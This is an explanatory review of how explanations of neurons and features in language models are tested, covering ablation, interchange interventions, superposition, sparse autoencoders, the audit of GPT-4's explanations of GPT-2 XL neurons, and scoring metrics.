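# Testing whether an explanation of a group of neurons is correct

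## What it means for an explanation of a group of neurons to be correct

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. These computations develop during training, which adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are good, so researchers try to work out afterwards what the network is doing. They often report a short statement about a small part of it, such as "this neuron responds to French text" or "these neurons together recognise years". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) criticises the field for commonly treating such statements as conclusions when they were still hypotheses. Testing them is hard, partly because the same statement can mean different things, and evidence against one meaning may not count against another.

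### Neurons, heads, directions and features

Most of these networks are language models. A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. It is built from a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to a list of numbers that the network keeps for every token. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. The other layers contain the neurons and work on one token at a time. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function that lets large positive totals through and turns negative ones into roughly zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero.

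A layer with 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations for each token, which together form a point in a space with 1,000 axes. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of the neurons, treated as a single quantity. A single neuron is the direction with weight 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron. Researchers call a direction a feature when they take it to represent one concept. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) formally defines features this way, but what counts as one concept is less settled.

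### Three claims about a single neuron

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a neuron that fires on French text and almost nowhere else. This is a claim about the neuron's inputs. To test its effect on the model's outputs, they held the neuron at zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. In a model with 70 million weights and about 12,000 neurons, the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 8% on French text and hardly moved on other text. The effect was much smaller in a model with 6.9 billion weights and about 524,000 neurons, where zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

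Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that, because many tokens occur in several languages, such neurons signal the language so that later layers can interpret the token correctly. (Another of their neurons fires on the word "return" only in code written in the programming language Go.) This is a claim about a step in the model's computation, which goes beyond when the neuron fires and what removing it damages. A neuron could fire on French, and removing it could make the model worse at French, even if the neuron only raised the probability of common French words.

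In practice, some of these claims can be true without the others. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) points out that two neurons may both fit the label "numerical values" even though one, in an early layer, detects a number and the other, in a later layer, compares two numbers.

To test a claim about inputs, a researcher collects texts, decides which of them fit the explanation, and records which ones activate the neuron. Precision is the share of fitting texts that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating texts that fit. Suppose 100 of the texts are French, and the neuron fires on 80 of those and on 80 others. The explanation "French" has precision 0.8 and recall 0.5. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), here about 0.62, and is low if either one is low. Correlation measures how closely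 the predicted activation strengths match the pattern of the real ones. It is 1 when the two have a perfect increasing linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

(A warning for anyone who goes to the papers. These are Huang and colleagues' definitions, in which the explanation predicts the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues predict the concept from the neuron, so the two words trade places.)

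All of these scores depend on the collection. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that picked out the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. Yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations by count. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among ordinary tokens that they barely affected the summary statistics.

### Encoded and used

A neuron may pass every test of this kind and still have no effect on the network's output. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, distinguish encoded information from used information. A neuron encodes a property, such as the tense of a verb, if an observer could read the property from its activation. The network uses that information only if its output depends on it. Antverg and Belinkov used several methods to rank the 768 neurons in a layer of a multilingual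 model by how much they reveal about grammatical properties. They then tested how well a probe, a small classifier, could read a property from a few highly ranked neurons, and whether altering such neurons changed the model's words in the right way. Different rankings did best on the two tests, and the encoded and used information overlapped only partly.

Finding out what a network uses requires intervening on it. The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with zero, its average, or its value on a random text to see what changes. A more targeted method, the interchange intervention, runs the network on one input while giving the chosen neuron the value it takes on another. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the network runs on the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but the neuron gets its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year,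 the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

The choice of replacement values can change the result of a test. In one of Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, zeroing the 50 neurons that ranked highest for grammatical gender in Spanish produced errors in 1% of predictions, none of them a change of gender. Shifting the same neurons towards their values for the opposite gender produced errors in 49% of predictions, and in 37% of all predictions the model gave the right word in the wrong gender. The null result from zeroing was therefore not evidence that the neurons were unused. However, the shift was up to eight times the average difference between the genders, so it shows that later layers can use these neurons but is only weaker evidence that they ordinarily do.

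### Two neurons with the same job

Ablation can also fail because neurons are redundant, which is a separate problem from the choice of replacement value. Suppose two neurons have activations *a* and *b* that both equal 1 on French text and 0 on English text, and an output fires if *a* + *b* is at least 1. On French text the sum is 2. Removing either neuron alone lowers the sum to 1, so the output still fires, but removing both stops it. Somebody who ablates neurons one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither neuron contributes to the output.

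*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects this with an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither rock caused the bottle to shatter.

Running the experiment in the other direction as well fixes this. On English text, both neurons are at 0, and setting *a* to 1 makes the output fire. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that removing a value tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, while inserting it tests whether it is sufficient. Neither result implies the other, as small changes to the example show.

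| How the output depends on *a* and *b* | French, *a* removed | French, both removed | English, *a* set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires if *a* + *b* is at least 1 | fires | silent | fires |
| Fires if *a* + *b* is at least 2 | silent | silent | silent |
| Equals *a* + *b* | 1 instead of 2 | 0 instead of 2 | 1 instead of 0 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these an OR gate, an AND gate and an ADDER gate. They prove that removing values recovers every member of an AND or ADDER gate but not of an OR gate, while restoring values recovers every member of an OR or ADDER gate but not of an AND gate. The smallest group that reproduces a behaviour therefore needs only one member of each OR gate. One researcher may name the first neuron and another the second, and both explanations will reproduce the output perfectly but leave out half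 of the mechanism.

It is unclear how often this happens in real models. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model of components that are fully redundant at the same moment, and thought that effects more often add. There were confirmed cases of a related pattern, in which some attention heads have little effect until a researcher disables another head, and then take over its work. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the replacement is partial, making up about 70% of the lost effect in one study, so disabling the original head understates its importance but still shows that it matters. Checking every combination of neurons would settle the question, but 20 neurons have more than a million combinations. Mueller suggests a stepwise search, interventions in both directions, and practice on small networks with redundancy deliberately built in, where the right explanation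 is known.

### What a claim about a group may mean

"These neurons detect French" has at least four readings, and they call for different tests.

The claim may mean that every neuron in the group detects French. Each neuron then has to pass on its own, and a single failure refutes the claim. As the last example showed, though, an ablation that has no effect is not enough to count as a failure.

An explanation such as "this group detects French" may mean that a weighted sum of the neurons' activations detects French. Huang and colleagues express this as a formula in which, for some weights *w* and constant *c*, the quantity *w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *c* is above zero on exactly the inputs that fit the explanation. The neurons can be poor detectors individually. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on the phrase "social security" and are mostly inactive when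 only one of the two words is present. Each also fires on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. A researcher who chooses the weights after seeing the data can get a decent fit from a large enough set of arbitrary neurons, so the result needs to be tested on new texts and compared with results from randomly chosen groups.

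The members of a group may also perform different parts of one step. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a small example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together and raises the probability of "Prize". Because neither member completes the phrase alone, the test should be whether the neuron depends on what the head copies, not whether each member fits the group's label.

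Finally, the neurons in a group may only share a category. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire on the names of athletes, one for each of several sports. "Athlete neurons" is a fair name for the set, but only one of them fires for any given athlete, and calling them that does not imply that anything later in the network combines them. Most of these neurons also responded to other words about their sport, but the hockey neuron seemed to respond to words about Canada. A claim that neurons share a category is easy to defend but not very informative, because it predicts nothing about the output.

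Suppose no single neuron identifies a concept but three together do. They might be unspecific neurons whose weighted sum identifies the concept, or a family of specialists like the athlete neurons. Gurnee and colleagues raise a third possibility, that each neuron has a clear meaning of its own. For example, a model might represent living female footballers through one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. If the three neurons fire at the same time, they are not a family of specialists, whose members fire at different times. Telling the other two explanations apart requires looking at what else each neuron fires on.

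### Three concepts in two neurons

The neurons behind "social security" are polysemantic: they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues looked closely at one in an early layer of their smallest model, which fires on "prime factors", on "International Coven" and on a great variety of other fragments. Of the 20 inputs that excited it most in a very large sample of text, 16 contained the same piece of a German word. A researcher who read only that list would have written a confident and badly incomplete label. (How many neurons are really like this is in dispute; the opposing thesis is in the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).)

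The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the storing of more concepts than there are neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated it in small networks that had to encode the values of many concepts in a few hidden units and then recover them. The networks kept only the most important concepts when concepts were common, but when concepts were rare, they stored more concepts than they had units by letting the concepts' directions overlap. For three equally important and rare concepts in two units, the best arrangement places the directions 120 degrees apart.

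Call the concepts French, computer code and legal text, and turn the triangle so that French lies at (0.87, 0.5), code at (−0.87, 0.5) and legal text at (0, −1). The two numbers are the activations of the two neurons, which in this toy network may be negative. To recover a concept, the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's direction, adds the products, and turns a negative total into zero. (Elhage and colleagues' networks also add a constant, left out here.)

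| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered | With neuron 1 at zero | With neuron 2 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.87 | 0.5 | French 1 | French 0.25, code 0.25 | French 0.75 |
| Code | −0.87 | 0.5 | code 1 | French 0.25, code 0.25 | code 0.75 |
| Legal text | 0 | −1 | legal text 1 | legal text 1 | nothing |

Tested alone, neuron 1 fires on French and nothing else, so the label "French" has perfect precision and recall. But zeroing it hurts code exactly as much as French, because the network can no longer tell them apart. Neuron 2 fires on French and code. Zeroing it reduces the strength of both by a quarter and eliminates the representation of legal text, even though the neuron never fires on legal text. Nobody would guess from firing alone that the network represents legal text. The correct explanation describes the directions, each of which is a different weighted sum of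 the same two neurons.

The overlap causes errors when concepts occur together. If French and code do, the activations add up to (0, 1) and the network recovers each at half strength. If all three do, the activations cancel and the network recovers nothing. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and it is tolerable only because rare concepts seldom occur together.

The representation of French here is also distributed, because it is a pattern over several neurons. Distribution differs from superposition, which concerns how many concepts share the neurons rather than how many neurons represent each concept. A single neuron can represent two concepts, one with its positive values and the other with its negative values, which is superposition without distribution. A network with more neurons than it needs can spread one concept over many of them without superposition.

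### Sparse autoencoders

The directions are given in the triangle example, but researchers have to find them in a real layer. Older methods such as principal component analysis cannot return more directions than there are neurons, so they cannot give each concept its own direction if the layer holds more concepts than neurons. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second, small network trained on the activations of one layer. Its first half converts those activations into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero for any one token. Its second half stores one direction per feature, multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, and adds the results to rebuild the original activations. It is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately from few active features. An ideal SAE with room for three features would return French, code and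 legal text when applied to the triangle.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The features an SAE learns also depend on the text used to train it. SAEs trained on chat transcripts have a good feature for refusing harmful requests, which SAEs trained on general text tend to lack.

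SAE features raise the same questions as neurons. Someone still has to label each feature and test the label, and a concept may be spread over several features, just as it was over several neurons. A standard SAE learns only to reconstruct activations, so a feature can initially be taken only as something the layer encodes. Finding out whether the network also uses it again requires an intervention.

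## GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of these 307,200 neurons and then score the explanations. Until then, researchers had mostly explained neurons by hand, which is too slow for large models. OpenAI's paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. However, more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and later that year Huang and colleagues tested whether these explanations deserved their scores.

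### How GPT-4 wrote and scored the explanations

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the first step. Bills's team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded the activations. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest activations and gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, with the neuron's activation next to each token. GPT-4 replied with a phrase such as "days of the week".

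GPT-4 then acted as a simulator: given the explanation and a text, but not the activations, it guessed how strongly the neuron fired on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that each guess is an average weighted by the simulator's probabilities. If the simulator gives a probability of one half to 0 and one half to 8, the guess is 4. The simulation score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Bills's team computed it on ten texts per neuron, five that contained very high activations and five random ones. They included the high-activation texts because most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict.

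The average score was 0.151, according to Choi and colleagues. Scores fell in later layers and in larger models, and OpenAI describes most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting. (Anyone who uses the published activations should know about a bug. OpenAI had computed them with a slightly different version of the fixed function inside each neuron. Its notice of August 2023, of which Ecosyste.ms keeps a copy, gives a median error of 0.009 for GPT-2 small, a smaller model in the same family.)

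The layout of the prompt accounts for little of GPT-4's low average score. The original prompt had a number after every token, which made the text hard to read. Lee and colleagues replaced the numbers with a plain excerpt and a list of the tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it went from 0.121 to 0.124, which is within the margin of error. Five of the authors also rated explanations by looking at displays of the neurons' activations. They gave GPT-4's explanations from the original prompt an average of 4.4 out of 5, on neurons from a set where such explanations had a mean simulation score of only 0.23. Part of the gap may come from the simulator, which was also a version of GPT-3.5. Even so, people who look at a neuron's strongest activations can easily be satisfied with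 an explanation that predicts the neuron badly.

Another possible cause of the low scores is that neurons are polysemantic. Bills's team therefore searched for directions that were easier to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated the last two steps (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). In layer 10, these directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. Some of the gain comes from selecting directions for their score, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves.

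Bills's team also devised a score that involves an intervention. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They compared this with the change from replacing every activation with the neuron's average:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average)

A score of 1 means that the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and a score of 0 means that they preserve it no better than a constant would. Calculating this score takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which roughly agreed with it. But even the ablation score only tests whether the explanation correctly describes which inputs activate the neuron, because a perfect copy of the real activations would leave the output unchanged whatever the neuron does to it. In OpenAI's example,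 a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might help to count sentences. The explanation "full stops" could get a perfect score in both cases.

### Testing the explanations on new sentences

About 1,700 explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of them. They treated each explanation as a set of strings. An explanation is correct if the neuron fires on every string in its set and on nothing else. The set for "years between 2000 and 2003" contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", as well as endless other phrases such as "the year before 2002", so a test can use only a few of these phrases.

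An explanation can therefore fail in two ways, and each requires different test sentences. To find strings that fit the explanation but do not activate the neuron, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit and write a sentence around each. To find strings that activate the neuron but do not fit, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activate it and asked GPT-3.5 which of them matched the explanation. They checked the results by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 is unreliable on spelling because it processes text as tokens rather than letters, so they used a small program to check matches for explanations such as "words that begin with *an*".

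GPT-4's explanations had an average precision of 0.64, an average recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 score of 0.56. On average, a neuron did not activate on about a third of the strings that fitted its explanation, and half of the strings that activated it did not fit. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 score of zero, so GPT-4's explanations do contain information about their neurons. However, the explanations tested were the best 0.6% of the collection.

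The errors often suggested a better explanation. One neuron, labelled "days of the week", also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and the days it missed did not follow "on". Another was labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "negligible" and "drastic", and the neuron fired about as strongly on the large changes as on the small ones. Of 100 explanations they inspected for missing content, at least six left out an opposite meaning that the neuron also fired on. In most of the others, the neuron fired on something coherent but unrelated to the label, as a polysemantic neuron would.

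The recall figure is arguably too harsh, because the test counts any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI claimed only that an explanation scoring 0.8 covers most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. A neuron that fires strongly on years and faintly on many other words would have low recall under the label "years", even though the label describes its strongest responses well. This objection applies less to the precision of 0.64, which was lowered by strings that fit the explanation but did not activate the neuron at all.

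### Why a high score can hide a false explanation

Huang and colleagues show that an explanation can be half wrong and still get a perfect simulation score. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" while GPT-4 explains it as "years 2000 and 2001". The five top-activating texts all contain "2000", and the simulator correctly predicts that the neuron fires on it. The error affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts.

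If 0.1% of texts contain "2001", the five random texts all lack it with probability 0.999⁵, or about 0.995, so the chance of exposing the error is about 0.5%. This estimate ignores the possibility that a top-activating text mentions both years, which would make the error somewhat easier to catch. A researcher would need nearly 700 random texts for an even chance of finding one that contains "2001". When the researcher instead writes test sentences from the explanation, half of them contain "2001". The neuron does not activate on those, so the precision is 0.5.

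The same arithmetic applies to a neuron that fires strongly on "2000" and more weakly on "pizza". If the top five texts are all about the year and only 0.1% of texts mention pizza, the explanation "2000" will almost always look complete.

The 300 neurons all had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1. Within that range, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a higher simulation score is no reason to trust an explanation more. Such a narrow range weakens almost any correlation, though, so an explanation with a score of 0.9 may still be better than one with a score of 0.2.

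### Groups of neurons

Several neurons in a layer often have similar explanations, so they might represent a concept together even if each one detects it poorly. For each of the 300 explanations, Huang and colleagues selected the neurons with the most similar explanations. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, to separate strings that fit the explanation from strings that do not. They trained the probe on extra sentences and scored it on the test sentences. They did the same with randomly chosen neurons from a layer.

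| Neurons in the group | F1, neurons with similar explanations | F1, random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Part of the score comes from the probe itself, which can move the threshold at which a neuron counts as firing or treat low activation as the signal. These adjustments alone raise the score of a single random neuron from 0 to 0.29. With more neurons, the probe has more weights to adjust.

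A raw F1 score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose somebody claims that 16 neurons jointly detect days of the week, and reports an F1 of 0.73. If 16 random neurons reach 0.69, as they did here on average, the choice of neurons contributed only 0.04, and nearly any group of that size could have had the same label. Even a detector that fires on everything gets an F1 of 0.67 if half of the test strings fit the label, because under these definitions its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5.

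Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference shrinks because the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones. Alternatively, the layer may spread information about most concepts so widely that a probe can recover some of it from any 16 neurons. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but both count against the claim that these 16 neurons in particular are the detector.

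### Swapping activations between prompts

A probe can only show that a group encodes a concept. To test whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons in the way the explanation implies, Huang and colleagues turned to interchange interventions. In their example with the prompt "The year after Y is", let *b* be the prompt with 2023, *s* the prompt with 2000, and *a*(*s*) the activation of neuron *a* on *s*. If the neuron carries the year, then

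output(*b*, with *a* set to *a*(*s*)) = output(*s*)

The equation must hold for every pair of prompts built from the template. The model must also answer all the unaltered prompts correctly, since otherwise it might have answered wrongly even without the swap.

The real experiment covered six concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and names of people, which together account for about 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations. Each concept had two tasks. For numbers, the model had to convert miles into kilometres and decide whether a person was born before or after the year of a war. For locations, it had to name a country's capital and the city where a landmark is. The researchers made 256 pairs of prompts per task and measured the share of pairs for which the equation held.

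The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer as the explanation predicted. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because redundant neurons can hide the effect of a swap, just as they can with an ablation. The researchers also acknowledge that they may have missed a suitable task, so each failure makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

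Swapping many neurons at once avoids the problem of redundancy. The researchers swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer, choosing them by GPT-4's explanations and scores, at random, or by how well each neuron's activation tracked the concept in the test prompts. If the explanations identify the right neurons, choosing by explanation should work better than choosing at random, but on most tasks it did not. Only the neurons chosen by explanations about numbers did better than random ones, and they still did far worse than neurons chosen by their activations.

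So some neurons do matter, but GPT-4's explanations mostly fail to identify them. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept produced 80% of the effect of swapping the entire layer, though that 20% is still 1,280 neurons. In the middle and later layers, swapping even a whole layer had little effect unless the researchers swapped several consecutive layers together. Someone who used GPT-4's explanations to choose which neurons to edit would have done about as well choosing at random.

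The comparison is somewhat biased against the explanations, for two reasons. First, the neurons chosen by activation were selected using the test prompts themselves. Second, only 0.1% of the explanations concern plural forms, or about six neurons in an average layer, while the smallest set had 64, so most neurons in any set chosen for plurals had other explanations. The test is much more informative for numbers, which account for 13% of the explanations and are also where GPT-4's choices beat chance.

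### Doubts about words and about neurons

Huang and colleagues doubt that an English phrase is a good form for an explanation. For example, GPT-4 explains one neuron as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the explanations contain the words "related to". The explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. A person could clarify such a description when asked, but users of the dataset have only the stored phrase. The vagueness also affects the tests, because someone has to decide which strings fit an explanation before calculating precision or recall.

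A restricted form of English with fixed meanings would help. But people would need training to read it, and the researchers argue that a programming language might then work better. Atkinson and Feucht agree that the hard problems are conceptual, namely which units to explain and what an explanation should look like.

Huang and colleagues also doubt that the individual neuron is the right unit to explain, because the unrelated activations suggest that one neuron takes part in several concepts and the swaps suggest that one concept needs hundreds of neurons. They therefore consider explanations of how groups of neurons act together more promising.

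### Later explainers

Simulation scoring remained popular after the audit. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists eleven studies that used it and only three that tested descriptions by intervening on the model. Feldhus and Kopf also object that the simulator is itself an opaque language model, so a high score may reflect the simulator's ability to guess patterns more than the quality of the description.

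Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, kept the same score but improved the search for explanations that score well. They described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, at a cost of about 4.6 cents per neuron. These neurons can have positive or negative activations, so each neuron got a separate description for each sign. For example, one neuron activates positively on mentions of the East Coast of the United States and negatively on mentions of the West Coast. For each sign, a version of GPT-4o mini trained for the purpose wrote 25 candidate descriptions, a specially trained simulator scored them, and the highest-scoring one went into the database.

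On 100 neurons, these descriptions averaged 0.61 on fresh texts, against 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. The expert could also use the simulator to revise descriptions, but wrote only about three per neuron. With a simulator that had no special training, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. These figures can't be compared with the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, because the model, the texts and the simulator all differ. The scoring texts were the 20 with the highest activations and five random ones, so the "2000 and 2001" problem remains. Choi and colleagues call for a score based on precision, and mention "bible" neurons that were active on texts with no biblical content.

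Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, changed the evidence the explainer gets. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers to the ones the model keeps for that token. At the end, the model multiplies the total by a matrix to score every possible next token. Their method VocabProj applies that matrix to the neuron's list alone and gives the explainer the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. A second method, TokenChange, sets the neuron to a high value while the model reads 32 random excerpts, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

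They then tested the descriptions against both the neuron's inputs and its effect on the model's output. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. In the output test, the target model wrote one set of short texts with the neuron held at high values and two more sets, each with a different random neuron held high. A language model judge had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. The pass rates on 2,560 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were as follows.

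| Source of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Choi and colleagues' database | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three methods, descriptions joined | 84.9% | 44.6% |

The input test is lenient because any difference in the right direction passes. On the output test, descriptions based on top-activating texts barely beat guessing, including the ones that had outscored a human expert. This agrees with the result of the swaps in GPT-2 XL, which used a different model and intervention. The output-based descriptions did better but still failed more than half the time. For these neurons, the joined descriptions did not beat the best single method on either test, although combining methods clearly helped for SAE features in another model, Gemma-2 2B.

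The text that activates a feature and the words the feature makes more likely can also suggest a meaning together that neither suggests alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a feature that activates on text about business competition and makes words about war more likely, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". They compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 SAE features and found that 41% of the pairs were similar and 13% had no clear relation. In the remaining pairs, either the output-based description was more general or the two descriptions complemented each other.

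Output-based descriptions can also help researchers find text that activates "dead" features, which are features that no text in their collection activates. Using the descriptions and tokens from VocabProj and TokenChange, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 such features in Gemma-2 2B. Of the features that the SAEs had learned from the running list of numbers kept for each token, 62% were activated by at least one prompt, compared with only 9% of those learned from the output of neuron layers. This test is lenient, since one activation in 1,600 attempts is enough, and many of the successful prompts contained only one token after the marker that opens a text. Still, a feature may appear dead only because the collection lacks the kind of text that activates it.

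These methods describe a neuron through tokens, so they may do badly on a neuron that tracks something without a natural word for it, such as a token's position in the text. Also, holding a neuron at a high value shows what it can make the model write, which may differ from what it contributes at its usual values.

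## Eighteen scores for agreement between an explanation and a neuron

The explanations in the audit of GPT-2 XL had simulation scores of at least 0.8 but an average F1 score of 0.56. When two scores disagree this much, a researcher needs a reason to trust one over the other. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) collects the scores used in 19 studies, adds some standard statistical ones, and tests whether each of the resulting 18 scores distinguishes correct explanations from incorrect ones.

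### Two lists of numbers

The NeuronEval framework treats every score as a comparison between two lists. The activation vector *a* lists the neuron's activation on each of a set of inputs, such as images or tokens. The concept vector *c* lists how well each input fits the explanation, usually as 1 for a fit and 0 otherwise, or as a probability. In simulation scoring, *c* contains the language model's predictions. Other studies get *c* from human raters, from existing labels, or by generating new inputs from the explanation.

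Several scores need yes-or-no values, so researchers often count a neuron as firing only on the inputs with the highest activations, such as the top 5%. Let N be the number of inputs on which the neuron fires, C the number that fit the explanation, and B the number that do both. Then

recall = B / N

precision = B / C

intersection over union (IoU) = B / (N + C − B)

F1 = 2B / (N + C)

In 2017, David Bau and colleagues based Network Dissection, an early automatic method for labelling neurons in image models, on IoU. They used images with human-labelled pixels and gave each neuron the concept whose pixels overlapped most with the areas that activated it. Since F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), the two scores always rank explanations in the same order.

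Two more scores use the strength of the activations:

mean activation difference = (average of *a* where the concept is present) − (average of *a* where it is absent)

correlation = average over inputs of (*aᵢ* − mean of *a*)(*cᵢ* − mean of *c*) / (σₐ σ꜀)

Here σₐ and σ꜀ are the standard deviations of the two lists.

### A neuron that fires on pets

Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on pets, and six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three. Four possible labels score as follows, with F1 added for comparison.

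| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because it covers every image that activates the neuron, and the three wild animals do not affect recall. "Dog" and "cat" each have perfect precision because the neuron fires on every dog and every cat, and the other images it fires on do not affect precision. A label can therefore get a perfect score for recall when it is too broad, or for precision when it is too narrow.

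This matters because the most common human evaluation measures only recall. Raters see the images that activate a neuron most and say whether the label fits them. Raters who saw two dogs and a cat would accept the label "animal".

Real labels can be too narrow, because they cover only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron, or too broad, because they leave out a necessary context. The label "days of the week" from the audit of GPT-2 XL had both faults.

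### Missing and extra labels

The researchers turned this example into two tests. Both tests start with the correct concept vector for a neuron. The Missing Labels test changes each 1 to 0 with probability one half, which makes the concept too narrow. The Extra Labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which makes the concept too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of the neurons.

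They ran the tests on real units in eight settings, covering image and language models, neurons in hidden and final layers, and linear probes. They also simulated ideal neurons that match a concept exactly but fire at different frequencies. An example with an ideal neuron shows why many scores fail. Suppose its activation is 1 on 10 of 10,000 inputs and 0 on the rest. The correct label scores 1 on every measure below. One altered label fits 5 inputs and the other fits 20.

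| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 | no |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | no |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.5 | no |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | yes |
| AUPRC | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | yes |

(Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the neuron and the label agree. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold for counting an input as a fit changes. Cosine similarity is a correlation that skips the step of subtracting the averages.)

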